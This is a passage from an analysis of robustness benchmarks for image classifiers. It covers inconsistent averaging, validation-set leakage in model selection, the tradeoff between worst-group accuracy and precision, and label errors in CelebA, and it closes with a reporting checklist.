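Jo and colleagues took some baseline scores from earlier papers, which might explain one odd number, but they ran DFR on Colored MNIST themselves. DFR's average score fell by 14.3 points after the shift. This is the expected drop if only the rotated group got worse and the average weights each group by its share of the test set. Weighting by shares of the training set would have given a drop of only 3.2 points.

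By contrast, the average ERM accuracy listed for Waterbirds does seem to be weighted by training proportions. The average is 97.3%, and the worst-group accuracy is 62.6%. The worst group, waterbirds on land, makes up about 11% of the test images, so a plain average over those images couldn't exceed 95.9% even if the model made no other errors.

The "average" column therefore probably mixes two definitions, which anyone can check with the released code. The mixing doesn't affect the worst-group scores, and it makes little difference on CelebA, where the group proportions are nearly the same in training and test. If researchers published the accuracy and size of every group, readers could calculate whichever average they needed.

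### Which network gets tested?

Training produces many candidate networks, and researchers must choose one. For CelebA, Jo and colleagues list two learning rates, three weight penalties and four values of the term that Group DRO adds for small groups, with 30 passes through the data. Trying every combination and saving the network after each pass would give 720 candidates, before varying the radius ε. They choose the network with the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation set.

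The kind of minority image in that set can change the result. Here are two invented candidates:

| | Blond men without glasses | Blond men with glasses |
|---|---|---|
| Network A | 85% | 55% |
| Network B | 80% | 68% |

If the blond men in the validation set have no glasses, the rule picks network A, which scores 55% on the test. If they wear glasses, it picks network B, which scores 68%. The 13-point difference comes entirely from the choice of network, although neither network trained on a blond man with glasses. The higher score measures how well the method does when someone already has labelled examples of the new kind.

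The leak is worse for methods that train on the validation set. Rudner and colleagues fine-tune a network on a resampled validation set in which rare groups are sampled more often. In their mildest setting, each group's share of the resampled set is inversely proportional to its original size. CelebA's validation set has 182 blond men among 19,867 images, and they would make up about 90% of the resampled set. If those men wore glasses, the network would train heavily on the kind of image that the shifted benchmark is supposed to withhold.

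Choosing settings on training data alone avoids the leak. Jo and colleagues choose ε this way, by holding out the most atypical training images in each group, and the same procedure could be used to set the learning rate, the weight penalty and the stopping point for every method. Another option is to choose settings using a change in a different attribute. One could train on blond men who aren't smiling, choose the settings that work best on blond men who are, and only then run the glasses test.

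A related problem is how to choose a network when the validation images have no group labels at all. In SubpopBench, Yang and colleagues compared several rules with an ideal one that always picks the network with the best worst-group accuracy. The table shows how many points of worst-group test accuracy each rule lost:

| Choose the network with the highest | Average over six datasets | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
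| Accuracy on the worse class | 1.8 | 5.0 |
| Average of the class accuracies | 2.7 | 4.4 |
| Overall accuracy | 15.0 | 18.6 |

Worst-class accuracy needs only the ordinary labels and did surprisingly well, but it may do less well when the change is within a small group. Blond men are 6% of the blond people in CelebA's validation set, so a 30-point fall in accuracy on them would lower accuracy on the blond class by only 1.8 points. Choosing networks by worst-class accuracy can still work if those that recognise more blond women also recognise more blond men. That might not hold for the glasses split, and Yang and colleagues didn't test a split of that kind.

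Their procedure is also a good model because it gives every method the same number of attempts. They tried 16 random settings for each method on each dataset, then retrained each method with its best setting on three seeds. If one method gets more attempts than another, part of its lead may come from the extra attempts.

### What worst-group accuracy leaves out

A classifier can improve its worst-group accuracy by answering "blond" more readily. The cost appears in its precision, the share of its "blond" answers that are right. Take two invented classifiers and the men in CelebA's original test set, of whom 180 are blond and 7,535 are not:

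| | Blond men classified correctly | Non-blond men classified correctly | Men it labels "blond" | Share of those who are blond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious classifier | 60% | 99% | 183 | 59% |
| Generous classifier | 90% | 90% | 916 | 18% |

The generous classifier's worst-group accuracy among men is 30 points higher, but more than four in five of the men it labels "blond" are not blond. It would be better for finding every possible blond man, while the cautious classifier would be better for automatic labels that nobody checks.

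Yang and colleagues found the same conflict in trained models, where higher worst-group accuracy tended to come with higher accuracy on group-balanced data but lower worst-case precision. They point out that this matters especially in medical diagnosis, where low precision means many false alarms.

The hierarchical method's lead over Group DRO on the shifted CelebA may come from a lower threshold for labeling someone "blond". One could test this by adjusting each classifier's threshold until it labels, say, 5% of non-blond men "blond", and then comparing accuracy on the blond men. If the lead disappeared, the two methods would differ mainly in their thresholds.

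### Are the labels right?

All of these calculations treat CelebA's labels as correct. Wu and colleagues asked two people to label 1,000 of its images independently. The two disagreed about blond hair in 101 images, gender in 23 and eyeglasses in 3. In those 3 images, the glasses were pushed up onto the head.

Wu and colleagues also found 5,068 pairs of images in CelebA that show the same picture of a face, sometimes edited differently. The dataset's labels disagree on blond hair in 112 pairs and on eyeglasses in 10. Among the paired images, 7% of those labelled "blond" have a duplicate labelled "not blond".

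In *MAAD-Face* (2020), Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues had three people check 50 images with each label. They judged 3 of the 50 "blond" labels and 3 of the 50 "not blond" labels wrong. For eyeglasses, they judged 4 of the 50 positive labels wrong and none of the negative ones. The samples are small, and Terhörst and colleagues call their results indicators rather than absolute values. Wu and colleagues checked more images for eyeglasses and estimated error rates of 3.0% for positive labels and 0.43% for negative ones. They didn't estimate error rates for blond hair because they audited only attributes on which their two annotators agreed at least 95% of the time.

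An error rate of 6% for "blond" labels is weak evidence of the error rate among men with that label, since 94% of the training images labeled "blond" show women. The error rate among the men could be much higher, because non-blond men outnumber blond men by about 42 to 1 in the test set. If 0.5% of the non-blond men were mislabeled "blond", they would make up about 38 of the 180 images labeled as blond men, or 21%.

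Errors in the gender labels can have a similar effect. Wu and colleagues judged 4.2% of the "male" labels they checked to be wrong. At that rate, about 324 of the test images labelled "male" would show women. If these women were blond as often as the other women, about 66 of the 180 "blond men" would be blond women. The real number may be much lower, since the mislabelled images are unlikely to be typical of images of women, but even half as many would matter. They would probably make the group look easier to classify, because classifiers usually recognise blond women as blond.

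Wrong hair labels make the group look harder. If a share e of the group isn't really blond, and a classifier is right about a share a of blond men and a share b of non-blond men, its measured accuracy is

(1 − e)a + e(1 − b).

With a = 80%, b = 95% and e = 21%, the measured accuracy is 64%. A perfect classifier would score 79%.

Label errors can also produce an apparent loss from the shift, if they are more common among men with glasses. This is plausible because older men are more likely to wear glasses and grey hair can look blond in a photograph, but nobody seems to have checked. If 5% of the "blond" labels were wrong for men without glasses and 25% for men with them, a perfect classifier would lose 20 points of accuracy when the test switched from the first group to the second.

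The eyeglasses labels are much more accurate, but they still don't separate the groups completely. At an error rate of 0.43%, about five of 1,250 training images of blond men labelled as not wearing glasses would show men who are wearing them. Those few images could matter if a method learns a lot from its first examples of a new kind.

Checking every test image labelled as a blond man means looking at a few hundred photographs, which is far less work than relabelling all of CelebA. Someone should also check the men labelled non-blond whom several models classify as blond, since some of them may belong in the minority group. The checkers need a way to mark images in which the hair colour can't be determined. Wu and colleagues added such a category, "information not visible", when they corrected CelebA's labels for whether the mouth is slightly open.

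### A reporting checklist

A report on a benchmark of this kind should include:

1. The number of training, validation and test images for every combination of label, spurious attribute and within-group attribute, and the number of different people if photographs of the same person recur.
2. Files that list the images in each set, along with every model's prediction for every test image.
3. The score on the unshifted version, with the same labels and the same training code. On Waterbirds, correcting three species changed the scores more than the shift did.
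4. Both kinds of error for each value of the spurious attribute, such as blond men labelled "not blond" and non-blond men labelled "blond".
5. The rule for choosing settings and the stopping point, the number of settings tried for each method, and the kind of minority image in the validation set.
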